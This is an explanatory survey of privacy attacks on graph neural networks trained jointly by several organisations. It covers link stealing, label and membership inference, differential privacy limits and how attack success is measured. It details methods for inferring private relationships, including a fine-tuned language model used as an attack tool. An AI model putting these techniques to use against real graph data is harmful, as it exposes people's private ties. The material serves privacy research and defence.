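# Privacy threats to graph neural networks in collaborative training: what parties can infer about nodes, edges and relations between samples

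## How several parties train one graph neural network

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as people who know each other or papers that cite each other. Organisations that each hold part of such data can train one model together without pooling their data. Each keeps its records on its own machines and sends out only numbers that its part of the model computes from them. These numbers can still leak information about the records.

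*Link Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Graph Learning* (Zari, Xu and colleagues) describes a typical case. A social network company holds a graph of its users' connections. A second company, such as an online shop, has no graph but knows what the same people buy. Together they could recommend advertisements better than either could alone, but neither wants to give the other its database.

### Graphs and graph neural networks

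A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In the social network, every user is a node and every friendship is an edge. The adjacency matrix A represents the edges. It has one row and one column per node, and the entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. Each node also has features, which are numbers that describe it, such as a user's age and location. The matrix X contains the features of all nodes, with one row per node. A label is the category that the model should learn to predict, such as whether a user clicks on a certain advertisement. Zari and colleagues study node classification, the task of predicting a label for each node.

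An ordinary neural network makes a prediction about a user from that user's features alone, while a graph neural network also uses the neighbours' features, through a procedure called message passing. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) divides each message-passing layer into three operations. The model first computes a message for each of a node's neighbours from the current vectors of the two nodes. It then combines the messages with a function that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean, and uses the result to update the node's vector. After one layer, a node's vector depends on its direct neighbours, after two layers it also depends on their neighbours, and so on. The final vector is called the node embedding. When a party passes it on for further processing, it is also an intermediate representation.

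A standard version is the graph convolutional network, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its rule for one layer is:

H(k+1) = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H(k) W(k) )

H(k) is the matrix of node vectors at layer k, with one row per node, and H(0) is X. I is the identity matrix. Adding it to A gives every node an edge to itself, so that the sum includes the node's own vector. D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of row i of A + I, which is the number of node i's neighbours plus one. W(k) is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every node. σ is a non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

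The two factors D^(−1/2) set how much each neighbour counts. If d_i and d_j are the entries of D for two linked nodes, each node's vector enters the other's sum with weight 1/√(d_i d_j). For example, a user with three friends has d = 4. A friend who has no other friends has d = 2 and counts with weight 1/√8, about 0.35. A friend with 99 friends has d = 100 and counts with weight 1/√400, or 0.05, so links to very popular accounts matter less. The edges enter the formula only through A, from which D is computed, but they affect every row of the result.

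Training also uses nodes without labels. Kipf and Welling trained a two-layer model on citation graphs with labels for only 20 documents per class, but used the features and links of all the documents.

Two other designs appear repeatedly in papers on privacy attacks. GraphSAGE combines the vectors of a sample of each node's neighbours, which keeps computation manageable on large graphs. Graph attention networks replace the fixed weights 1/√(d_i d_j) with weights the model computes from the nodes' features.

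### Vertical training

The companies' combined data on their shared customers would form one large table, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns, while in horizontal federated learning they hold different rows.

*Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the participants by who has the labels. The active party has the labels and wants a model. Passive parties contribute features but no labels. A coordinator may run the process, though in practice the active party often does. For example, if an advertising firm has the record of who clicked on what, and a social network and a shop contribute features, the firm is the active party and the other two are passive parties.

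Before training, the parties have to line up their rows so that row 5, for example, refers to the same person at every company. They can do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic technique for finding the entries that several lists have in common without revealing the rest. The shop then knows which people are nodes in the shared part of the graph, but it doesn't have the edges.

Training then commonly follows split learning, which divides a neural network at one layer, the cut layer. Each data holder runs the layers below the cut (its bottom model) on its own data, and a server runs the layers above it (the top model). *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) adapted the scheme to medical institutions, for example a radiology centre that has images of patients and a pathology centre that has their test results. With a graph, one training step goes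 as follows.

1. The social network runs a graph neural network on its users' features and edges and obtains a matrix of representations, H_G. The shop runs an ordinary neural network on its own features and obtains H_S. Each matrix has one row per person. In the experiments of Zari and colleagues a row holds 16 numbers.
2. Both companies send their matrices to the active party.
3. The active party feeds the two matrices into the top model, which outputs a prediction for each person. It compares the predictions with the labels and computes the loss L, a number that measures how wrong they are.
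4. The active party works out how the loss would change with each weight of the top model, and adjusts those weights. It does the same for each number in the representations, and sends the resulting gradients back: ∂L/∂H_G to the social network and ∂L/∂H_S to the shop.
5. Each company combines the gradient it has received with its knowledge of its own bottom model. By the chain rule, the gradient for a bottom model's weights θ is the sum over all persons i of (∂L/∂H_i)(∂H_i/∂θ), where H_i is the company's representation of person i. The company then adjusts θ, and the next step begins.

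Zari and colleagues repeat these steps for 300 passes over the data. The gradients in step 4 have one row per person, so each time the shop receives a separate vector for every customer in the current batch. The table lists what each party in this arrangement holds or receives during training.

| | Shop (passive) | Social network (passive) | Advertising firm (active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | no | yes | no |
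| Features | its own | its own | none |
| Representations | its own | its own | both companies' |
| Gradients at the cut layer | its own | its own | both companies' |
| Predictions | no | no | yes |
| Labels | no | no | yes |

Some of these entries change in other arrangements. In many systems the active party also has features and a bottom model. In *Vertically Federated Graph Neural Network for Privacy-Preserving Node Classification* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), every party holds edges. One has social relations between the nodes, and two others have payment relations between the same nodes. Each party passes messages only along its own edges, and a server merges the resulting embeddings, for instance by averaging them. The server has no labels, so it sends the output of its last hidden layer to the party that has them, which computes the predictions and the loss. Vepakomma and colleagues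 describe a similar variant, the U-shaped configuration, in which the clients run the last layers of the network so that the labels never leave them.

Encryption could in principle hide all these messages, but it is slow. Chen and colleagues measured 18.65 seconds for one pass over a citation graph with their scheme, which leaves the server's part unencrypted, and 166.81 seconds with secure computation throughout. The split-learning systems that Li and colleagues survey work on unencrypted numbers, so the server can read each representation directly. Li and colleagues suspect that these systems avoid encryption because of its overhead.

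### Horizontal training

In horizontal training, the clients have the same kinds of features but different nodes. Sometimes each client has a collection of complete, unrelated graphs, as when several laboratories each hold the molecules they have studied. In other cases each client has one region of a larger graph, as when several banks each hold the accounts of their own customers.

The basic method is federated averaging. *OpenFGL* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of training, describes each round in four steps. Every client receives the current model from the server, trains it for a while on its own graph data, and uploads the new weights together with the number of samples it used. The server then averages the uploaded weights, giving more influence to clients with more samples. The difference between the weights a client received and those it uploads amounts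 to a gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This gradient has one entry per model weight and mixes the contributions of all the client's samples, whereas the gradients in split learning keep each person's row separate.

This is enough when clients hold separate molecules. When they hold regions of one graph, some edges run from one client's nodes to another's, and message passing needs the vectors at both ends. Bourgerie and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling these edges. In isolated inference, each client ignores the edges that leave its region. In collaborative inference, each client uploads the current vectors of its border nodes before every layer and downloads those of the neighbours it lacks. In their general algorithm, clients also send their final node embeddings to the server in both cases. Clients that train horizontally on a divided graph can therefore send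 information about single nodes as well as parameter updates.

### Why organisations train this way, and why edges are sensitive

Joint training can improve accuracy substantially. Chen and colleagues divided the features and edges of Cora, a graph of scientific papers, evenly between two parties. A model trained on only one party's half assigned about 61% of papers to the right field. Joint training raised this to 81%, close to the 81.5% of a model trained on the pooled data. With four parties, the accuracy of joint training fell to 73% because each party could pass messages only along its own quarter of the edges.

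Pooling the data would be simpler, but the law often restricts it. Li, Thapa and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws in California and China, and add that holders of medical or bank records are reluctant to share them anyway. Vertical training suits companies in different lines of business, which have complementary data and little reason to see each other as rivals. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) gives the example of a financial platform with data on its users' deposits and loans, and an e-commerce platform that has the same users' shopping histories.

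It is less clear how much of this happens outside research. ByteDance, Tencent, WeBank, JD and Baidu have all built software for vertical training, but Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that very few systems are in real use. They identify record matching as one obstacle. They drew samples of 1,000 databases from a large corpus based on Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and looked for pairs that could train together. Only 0.2% of the candidate pairs had records that matched completely, as most algorithms assume, and another 3.5% matched in part. The corpus is a rough stand-in for company data. Two firms that both know their customers' phone numbers should be able to match records much better, although they will rarely have exactly the same customers.

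In this kind of collaboration, the edges may be the most sensitive data a company has. Zari and colleagues mention private friendships and professional ties, and "even more sensitive associations". A link can be compromising even when both people's profiles are unremarkable. For example, an edge between a journalist and a civil servant may expose a source. Payment relations, like those in the setting of Chen and colleagues, can show who supports whom or who owes money to whom. An edge also concerns two people, so one of them cannot keep it private if the other's data reveals it.

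### The benchmark graphs

Most experiments in this field use a handful of public graphs. The sizes below are those of Zari and colleagues.

- Cora has 2,708 scientific papers from seven research fields, 5,278 citation links between them, and 1,433 features that record which words a paper uses.
- Citeseer is a similar citation graph with 3,327 papers, six fields, 4,552 links and 3,703 features.
- Amazon Photo has 7,650 products in eight categories, with 119,081 edges between products that customers often buy together and features taken from the words of product reviews.
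- Twitch is a group of graphs of users of the streaming platform, three of which (DE, EN and FR) appear here, with between 6,551 and 9,498 users each. Edges stand for followership, features cover things like preferred games and location, and the label is whether a streamer uses explicit language.

The counts vary a little from paper to paper, probably because researchers clean the data differently. Kipf and Welling, for instance, list 5,429 links for Cora. All these graphs are sparse. An edge joins 0.14% of the possible pairs of nodes in Cora, and 0.54% in the densest Twitch graph.

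Researchers create these datasets by splitting the feature columns of a single graph among simulated parties, rather than by collecting data from two companies with customers in common. By default, Zari and colleagues give half of the columns to the party that has no graph. Only the Twitch graphs contain links between people. The citations in Cora and Citeseer are public and only stand in for private relations.

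## What counts as a leak, and how it is measured

Adversaries in joint training may want different kinds of information. In the advertising example, the shop might want to know which of its customers are friends, while the social network might want to know who clicked on an advertisement. An attack that reveals one of these may be useless for finding the other.

### The targets

The most common target is a single edge. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defines link stealing as inferring whether an edge joins two nodes u and v of the training graph, given the trained model's outputs and some background knowledge. The answer is one entry of the adjacency matrix A.

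In vertical training, the adversary is often a company that has a row of data for each of the two people but no graph. To this company, the edge is a relation between two of its own samples, or a sample relation. The secret is still one entry of A, but this adversary already knows who the two people are and has its own data about them. *Your Labels are Selling You Out* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues) studies how sample relations leak. For horizontal training, *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edges within one client's region from edges between regions.

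| Target | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Does an edge join these two nodes? | Are these two users friends? |
| Sample relation | Does another party's graph link these two samples of mine? | Are these two customers friends on the social network? |
| Node label | Which category does this node belong to? | Did this customer click on the advertisement? |
| Node attribute | What value does this feature of the node have? | How old is this customer? |
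| Membership | Was this node in the training data? | Did the hospital train on this patient's record? |
| Ownership | Which client holds this node? | Which bank does this person use? |
| Label distribution | What share of a client's nodes has each label? | How much fraud does this bank have? |
| Whole adjacency matrix | Which of all possible pairs have an edge? | Who knows whom in the entire network? |

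Which of these are secret depends on the type of training. In vertical training, the active party wants to keep its labels from the passive parties. *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs* (2023) tests BlindSage, an attack on these labels that needs no prior knowledge of them. Membership is rarely a secret between these parties, because they learn which people take part when they match their records. Parties in horizontal training don't match records, so membership and ownership can both be worth hiding. A label distribution describes a client as a whole, so it is closer to a business secret than to a personal one.

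*Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition for the last row of the table. The adversary has a trained model f and a set K of other information, which can include any of the features, labels, representations and predictions. It looks for the matrix Â that maximises a score S(Â; f, K), such as how well the representations computed from Â match the observed ones. The adversary has to judge every pair of nodes, and even a small graph like Cora has 3,665,278 pairs.

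### Learning an edge and guessing it

Linked nodes tend to be alike, which is called homophily. *VertexSerum* (Ding, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 81% of the linked pairs in Cora belong to the same research field, against 18% of the unlinked pairs. An adversary can therefore be right about an edge either because the edge changed the numbers the adversary received or because the adversary noticed that the two nodes are alike and guessed. Papers often call both leakage.

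The same ambiguity exists for labels. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes an attack called homophily guessing, which guesses that a node has the most common label among its neighbours. The guess may often be correct, but it uses nothing that the model computed.

A counterfactual test shows whether training leaked a given edge. The evaluator deletes that edge from the graph, keeps all features, labels and other edges the same, retrains with the same random choices, and has the adversary guess again. If the guess changes, the adversary had learned of the edge from the training; if not, it would have named the pair anyway.

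Suppose Ann and Ben are each other's only friends and have identical hobbies, so both have the feature vector x. In one layer of a graph convolutional network, each has d = 2, so Ann's sum gives weight 1/2 to her own vector and 1/2 to Ben's. Leaving aside the learned weights and σ, which are the same for everyone, her new vector is x/2 + x/2 = x. Without the edge it would also be x. The edge doesn't change the representations, but an adversary who compares them will still correctly conclude that Ann and Ben are friends.

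The result is different if Ann and Ben have nothing in common, for example if Ann's features are (1, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1). With the edge, both get the vector (0.5, 0.5), and without it they keep their original features. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so theirs is 1 with the edge and 0 without it, and the adversary's guess depends on the edge.

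The other case is a tight community. Carol and Dan belong to the same rowing club and have the same 20 friends there. Suppose the model averages each person's features with those of their neighbours. If Carol and Dan are friends, both average the same 22 vectors and get identical results. If they are not, each averages 21 vectors, 20 of which are the same, and the results differ by only 1/21 of the difference between Carol's features and Dan's. The adversary will guess that they are friends either way. The representations do reveal that Carol and Dan belong to the same circle, because the resemblance would be much weaker without the 20 shared friends, but they don't reveal whether the two are friends. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit of this kind for dense graphs that consist of communities.

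Some attacks test for an edge by measuring its effect on the model's output. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) describes LinkTeller, in which the adversary changes one node's features and checks whether another node's output changes. In a model with a single layer of message passing, the second node's output responds only if an edge joins it to the first. With more layers, the change also reaches neighbors of neighbors, so a response is less clear evidence of an edge. *GRID* (2025) calls such attacks influence-based and those that compare outputs similarity-based.

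### The connection to differential privacy

Edge-level differential privacy turns the counterfactual comparison into a guarantee. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two graphs G₀ and G₁ that differ in exactly one edge, and for any set R of possible outputs,

P(M(G₀) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(G₁) ∈ R).

At ε = 0, the edge has no effect on the output. At ε = 1, the edge can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely. Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025), in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, also express this as a limit on detection. An adversary who knows the rest of the graph and accepts a probability α of claiming an edge where none exists can detect a real edge with probability at most e^ε·α. For ε = 1 and α = 5%, this limit is 13.6%.

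Edge-level differential privacy does not always stop an adversary from inferring a single edge, although many papers say it does. Hehir and colleagues show this with an example about a hive with two queens. Each other pair of insects cooperates with probability a if the queens cooperate, and with a lower probability b if they don't. Someone publishes the number of cooperating pairs plus a little random noise, which is enough to satisfy edge-level differential privacy. With 1,000 insects, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the count is about 150,000 if the queens cooperate and about 100,000 if they don't, while the noise for ε = 1 is typically around 1. Anyone who knows how the hive works can therefore tell whether the queens cooperate, even though their own pair adds at most 1 to the count.

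Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) explain why in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. Differential privacy limits the effect that one data point has on the output, without assuming anything about how data points depend on each other. It does not limit what the output reveals about that data point through other, correlated ones. Their example is a mother and son in a survey about a genetic disease, where the son's answer gives information about the mother's health whatever she reports. The counterfactual test has the same scope, since it deletes only the record of a friendship and leaves everything else unchanged, even though Ann and Ben might have taken up different hobbies if they had never met.

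Hehir and colleagues prove that the guarantee does extend to inference, with the same ε, if all edges are independent of each other. More generally, if the presence of one edge changes the probability of any arrangement of the remaining edges by at most a factor e^α, then the published output can change the odds that the edge exists by at most a factor e^(ε+α). Here α measures dependence, not false accusations. In the hive, α grows without limit as the number of insects increases. Social networks are less extreme, but their edges are not independent either, because friends of friends often become friends.

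### Whether a correct guess is a privacy violation

Some researchers hold that inference from general patterns should not count as a privacy violation. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smoker, Mr. S. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr. S smokes can infer that his risk is raised. The paper argues that the studies did not violate his privacy, since he need not have taken part in them, and that to say otherwise would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to measuring privacy by comparing an adversary's beliefs before and after a release, because this counts every general fact as a violation.

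The person concerned may see it differently. If an investigator works out that a civil servant is a journalist's source, the civil servant is in trouble whether the clue was a trace of the edge or a shared interest in chess. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode for a similar view, that a model poses a privacy risk if it makes guesses about individuals more accurate, even for people who were not in the training data.

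Their own experiments support this when the adversary knows little to begin with. They tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records and checked each method's 100 most confident predictions. For an adversary with 5,000 similar records, 62% of these predictions were correct without the model and 64% with full access to its internals, which is no real difference. With only 50 similar records, full access raised the figure from 24% to 50%, because the adversary learned about the population from the model.

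The dispute is partly about two different questions. One is whether training improved the adversary's guesses, which can be tested by comparing them with and without all the messages. Testing whether training exposed a particular edge means removing only that edge. Both questions matter for choosing a defence. If the shop can guess friendships from its own sales data, no change to the training will prevent it. If it needs a pattern from the messages to guess them, hiding single edges may not be enough.

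### Counting hits and false alarms

An attack usually gives each pair of nodes a score, such as the similarity of their representations, and predicts that pairs scoring above a threshold are linked. Four measures describe the result.

- The true positive rate is the share of real edges that the attack finds.
- The false positive rate is the share of unlinked pairs that it wrongly accuses.
- Precision is the share of accusations that are correct.
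- Accuracy is the share of all pairs, linked and unlinked, that the attack judges correctly.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the probability that a random linked pair scores higher than a random unlinked pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. He and colleagues mainly report AUC because their simplest attack has no natural threshold, so the adversary would have to choose one by hand.

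AUC and accuracy can both make an attack on a sparse graph look better than it is. Cora has 5,278 edges and 3,660,000 unlinked pairs of nodes, a density of 0.14%. Suppose an attack finds 90% of the edges and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 4,750 pairs correctly and 183,000 wrongly, so only about 2.5% of the flagged pairs are edges. Its accuracy is 95%, but an attack that flagged no pairs would reach 99.86%. Connecting this attack's point on the ROC plot to (0,0) and (1,1) with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.925, which most papers would count as a strong result.

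In general, if d is the share of linked pairs among those the adversary considers, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

precision = TPR · d / (TPR · d + FPR · (1 − d)).

For the same attack, with rates of 90% and 5%, this gives:

| Share of linked pairs (d) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.14% (all pairs in Cora) | 2.5% |
| 3% | 36% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

The last row matters because researchers commonly test on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, as Ding and colleagues note. AUC does not depend on d, so it would be the same in every row. *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (2026) still treats a high AUC as evidence that its attack copes with data in which only about 3% of the candidates are real links. The paper also reports average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is the better measure for this purpose.

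An attack with a high AUC can still be a real danger, because the adversary can accuse only the highest-scoring pairs instead of 188,000. Zari and colleagues suggest that an adversary who can estimate the graph's density should accuse just that share of pairs. In Cora this means about 5,278 accusations, as many as there are edges, so precision equals the true positive rate. AUC is a poor measure of how accurate these top guesses are because it averages over the whole curve, so papers would do better to report their precision directly.

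An adversary may also care about one particular pair. When the attack in the table flags a pair, the odds that an edge exists rise by a factor of 0.9/0.05, or 18. An investigator who first put the chance that the civil servant knows the journalist at 10% would then put it at 67%. Side information, such as a shared delivery address, can also raise the starting odds. But the calculation assumes that the attack works as well on these pairs as on random ones. People who share an address or a workplace are often alike in other ways, so unlinked pairs of this kind are easy to mistake for linked ones.

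### What the attack adds to a simple guess

An AUC should also be compared with what an attacker could achieve without the model. He and colleagues reached 0.977 on Citeseer using the model's outputs and all the background knowledge they considered, and 0.878 using only the similarity of the papers' features. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore required no access to the model. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) makes this comparison using baselines that have node attributes, graph features or both, but no model outputs.

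How much an attack gains over the baseline varies greatly between graphs. Wu, Fang and colleagues compared feature similarity with the similarity of representations from a trained two-layer graph convolutional network. On Cora, the AUC rose from 0.803 with features to 0.978 with representations. On a large graph of Amazon products, it rose from 0.520, hardly better than chance, to 0.945. On a graph of Reddit posts, it was 0.959 with features and 0.951 with representations, so an adversary who had the features gained nothing from this attack, despite its high AUC.

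An adversary could also simply guess that any two nodes with the same label are linked. On Cora, where the labels are research fields, this would give a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 18%, based on the shares that Ding and colleagues counted. The AUC would be about 0.815, although fewer than 1% of the guessed links would be real. The link attack that Ding and colleagues examined reached an AUC of 0.907 on the same graph.

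They therefore propose to test only pairs from the same class, where matching labels doesn't help. The AUC then fell from 0.907 to 0.874 on Cora and from 0.919 to 0.813 on Amazon Photo, so the attack still works without relying on label matching. The remaining signal could come from single edges or from smaller communities inside the class. Only deleting edges and repeating the attack would distinguish between these explanations.

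## What the adversary is assumed to know

An attack's AUC is hard to interpret without knowing what the adversary knew or could access. An attack that reaches 0.96 using only a model's predictions is more dangerous than one that needs half of the secret graph to reach the same score. Papers describe these conditions in a threat model, which covers the adversary's position in the protocol, whether it follows the protocol, which messages it sees, how much of the model it can inspect, and what auxiliary data it has.

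### Position, behaviour and access

The adversary may be the active party or a passive one in vertical training, and the server or a client in horizontal training. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) studies a client that has its own graph and sees the global parameters after every round. The adversary in *GraphDLG* (2026) eavesdrops on the connections between server and clients and collects each client's gradients and the model's parameters. Ordinary encryption of the connections would stop this eavesdropper, but a server that averages unprotected updates sees the same data, so the attack is more plausible for a curious server. *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (2026) assumes less, since its eavesdropper sees only the graph embeddings that clients share.

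Most of these adversaries are honest-but-curious. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) defends this assumption for servers run by separate organisations, which would lose more in reputation and legal costs by cheating than they could gain. This argument is reasonable for companies that have a contract with each other, but the threat of such losses doesn't prevent curiosity, because a company that analyses messages it was meant to receive leaves no trace. The paper also assumes that the adversary controls only one of three servers. Collusion would matter in the advertising example too, because if the shop and the advertising firm belonged to one group, they could combine the shop's sales data with the representations the firm receives from the social network.

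An adversary that deviates from the protocol can alter features or add nodes and observe how the outputs change. Zari and colleagues accept that such attacks can reveal more, but regard them as less realistic because they require additional powers. *GRID* points out that in a live social network, other users keep forming links, which also changes the outputs, and the adversary may mistake these changes for the effect of the edge it is testing.

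An adversary with black-box access sees only a model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its internals. He et al. leave out white-box access because the graph is often part of the model, so anyone who could inspect the model would already have the edges. This reasoning doesn't apply to joint training. In horizontal training, all clients have the weights W(k), but each keeps its own adjacency matrix A, so an adversary can know every weight without knowing the other clients' edges.

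### Eight levels of background knowledge

The usual description of auxiliary data comes from the link stealing paper that He and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in 2021. They attack a finished model that one organisation trained on its own graph. The adversary submits a node's ID and receives a prediction, a list of probabilities with one for each class. For example, a social network might use another company's tool to train a detector of fake accounts and send that company some of the predictions for debugging.

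Besides the predictions, the adversary may have any of the following: the node features (with the labels of a few nodes), part of the target graph, and a shadow dataset, which is a different graph whose edges the adversary knows. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight attacks, numbered 0 to 7.

Attack 0 uses the predictions alone. It measures the distance between two nodes' predictions and treats a short distance as a sign of an edge. Of the eight distance measures that He and colleagues tried, correlation distance worked best. For predictions p and q with means p̄ and q̄, it is

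1 − (p − p̄)·(q − q̄) / (‖p − p̄‖ ‖q − q̄‖).

Suppose there are three classes and the model gives Ann the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), Ben (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Carol (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The distance is 0.03 between Ann and Ben and 1.74 between Ann and Carol, so the adversary would guess that Ann knows Ben. This attack is unsupervised, meaning it needs no examples of known edges.

If the adversary has part of the graph, it can train a classifier on node pairs it knows to be linked or unlinked. The classifier's inputs include the eight distances, the products and differences of the two predictions, and their entropies, which measure how uncertain the model is about each node. With a shadow dataset, the adversary trains its own graph neural network on the shadow graph, then trains the classifier on that network's predictions and applies it to the target. The two graphs usually have different numbers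 of classes, so the classifier can't use the raw probabilities. Instead, it uses the eight distances and four combinations of the entropies, 12 numbers that can be computed for any number of classes.

He and colleagues tested the attacks on three citation graphs and five chemical graphs. The table gives the AUC for one citation graph, Citeseer, and one chemical graph, AIDS. Attack 2 has no entry because its results appear only in a chart in the paper.

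| Attack | Node features | Part of the graph | Shadow dataset | Citeseer | AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | 0.959 | 0.691 |
| 1 | no | no | yes | 0.965 | 0.730 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | – | – |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 0.967 | 0.763 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 0.969 | 0.875 |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | 0.977 | 0.925 |

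Background knowledge adds little to the attack on Citeseer, where the predictions alone are almost enough. It helps a great deal on AIDS, where knowing part of the graph helps most. Adding a shadow dataset to the partial graph weakens the attack, because the classifier can then no longer use inputs that depend on the number of classes. An adversary who has both would therefore do better to ignore the shadow dataset.

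Part of the graph is also the hardest of the three to obtain. In these experiments the adversary knows half of the edges, although He and colleagues report that the size of this share made little difference. A shop could learn of some friendships from public profiles or gift deliveries. But these would not be a random sample, and a classifier trained on people who display their friendships may do worse on people who hide them. *LinkThief* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a more hostile case, in which a rival social network combines leaked data from another network with its own graph. The attack uses the links around a pair of nodes to find edges between people whose predictions differ. For example, a model that predicts gender gives men and women different predictions, although many of them follow each other.

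Shadow datasets are easier to find, but choosing a good one is difficult. The table shows the result for whichever of the seven other graphs worked best, and the adversary can't identify that graph without knowing the target's edges. For Cora, Attack 0 reaches 0.929 without any auxiliary data. Attack 1 does better only with Citeseer as the shadow dataset (0.942), and with the other six graphs it reaches between 0.791 and 0.917. Choosing a graph from the same field is a good rule, but it can fail, since Pubmed is also a citation graph and makes the attack worse. *Who Owns This Sample* assumes the adversary knows only the category of the target graph, such as citation or social. This assumption is modest, but knowing the category isn't enough to identify a good shadow dataset.

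Attack 2 is most relevant to whether the adversary extracts edges or guesses them. An adversary with node features can train a reference model that predicts labels from features without any graph. If the graph neural network's predictions for two nodes are much closer than the reference model's, the graph probably made them closer. He and colleagues compared this difference with simpler measures. The distance between the nodes' features worked best on all five chemical graphs and one citation graph, and the distance between the predictions worked best on the other two citation graphs. So on six of the eight graphs, an adversary limited to one of these measures would have done best without using the graph neural network.

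### Inductive models and language models

He et al. attacked transductive models, which make predictions only for nodes in the graph they were trained on. When the adversary queries such a model about Ann, it uses all her friends, including Ben, to make its prediction. An inductive model also works for new people, but the user has to supply their features and neighbours. An adversary who doesn't know whether Ann and Ben are friends therefore has to leave that edge out of the query.

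*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* tests this case with adversaries that know nothing about the target graph, the direct neighbours of both nodes, or the neighbours' neighbours as well. All of them have the node features and a shadow dataset from the same distribution. The researchers created it by cutting each graph in half, which makes it a closer match than a real adversary could expect. These are the AUCs for an adversary who knows no edges of the target graph:

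| Graph | Features only | Predictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.748 | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| Pubmed | 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
| DBLP (citations) | 0.692 | 0.781 | 0.834 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.869 |
| LastFM (social) | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

The paper takes the improvement as evidence that inductive models leak information about links. But in these queries each node's only neighbour is itself, so the prediction for Ann depends only on her own features and the model's weights. Her friendship with Ben can affect it only through its small contribution to training those weights, and deleting that one edge and retraining would probably change very little. The adversary mostly gains a better way to compare people, because the model has learned which features indicate a person's class and members of one class are often linked.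 The attack is therefore largely an improved guess, though it requires access to the model.

Vertical training resembles the transductive case. The social network runs its own model on its complete graph, so the representations it sends out include the effect of each edge.

In *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also gave the adversary access to text. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open language model, to predict whether two papers were linked, given their titles, abstracts and predicted class probabilities. Because a language model can read probability lists of different lengths, one attack model can handle graphs with different numbers of classes.

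They call an adversary "white-box" if it knows some of the links, for example 2,000 in Cora, even though it does not see the model's parameters. With this knowledge, the language model judged 90.3% of Cora's test pairs correctly, compared with 87.8% for an ordinary neural network that used numerical features and predictions. On Pubmed the figures were 94.1% and 86.7%. The better results come from a stronger attack model and the additional text, so they don't show that the graph neural network leaked more than earlier attacks had found.

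Their "black-box" adversary knows no links, so it trains a model to predict whether two papers belong to the same category, then uses that model to predict links. This attack relies on homophily by design. It also suits citation graphs unusually well, because their nodes come with public abstracts that describe the subject. A shop's purchase records may reveal much less about which customers know each other.

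### What each party sees in vertical training

In vertical training, the protocol gives an adversary data about every person while the model is being trained, so the adversary doesn't need to query a finished model. Qiu and colleagues distinguish three attacks by how much the adversary knows, and Zari and colleagues define five by what it observes. It is important whether the observed numbers depend on the victim's edges, and how directly. With the social network as the victim, the table shows this for the shop as a passive party and for the advertising firm as the active party and server.

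| Data | Shop | Server | How the victim's edges affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The social network's representations, H_G | no | yes | directly, through message passing |
| Predictions | no | yes | through H_G |
| Gradients sent to the shop | yes | yes | through the predictions |
| The shop's representations, H_S | yes | yes | only through the shop's trained weights |
| The shop's features | yes | no | not at all |
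| Labels | no | yes | not at all |

Zari and colleagues list intermediate representations as known to both the client and the server, but the two are in very different positions. The server receives H_G, in which Ann's and Ben's rows normally change when the two become friends. Wu, Fang and colleagues assume this kind of access in two-party vertical training, where party B obtains the representations that party A computes from its graph. Their adversary has neither the node features nor the model's parameters.

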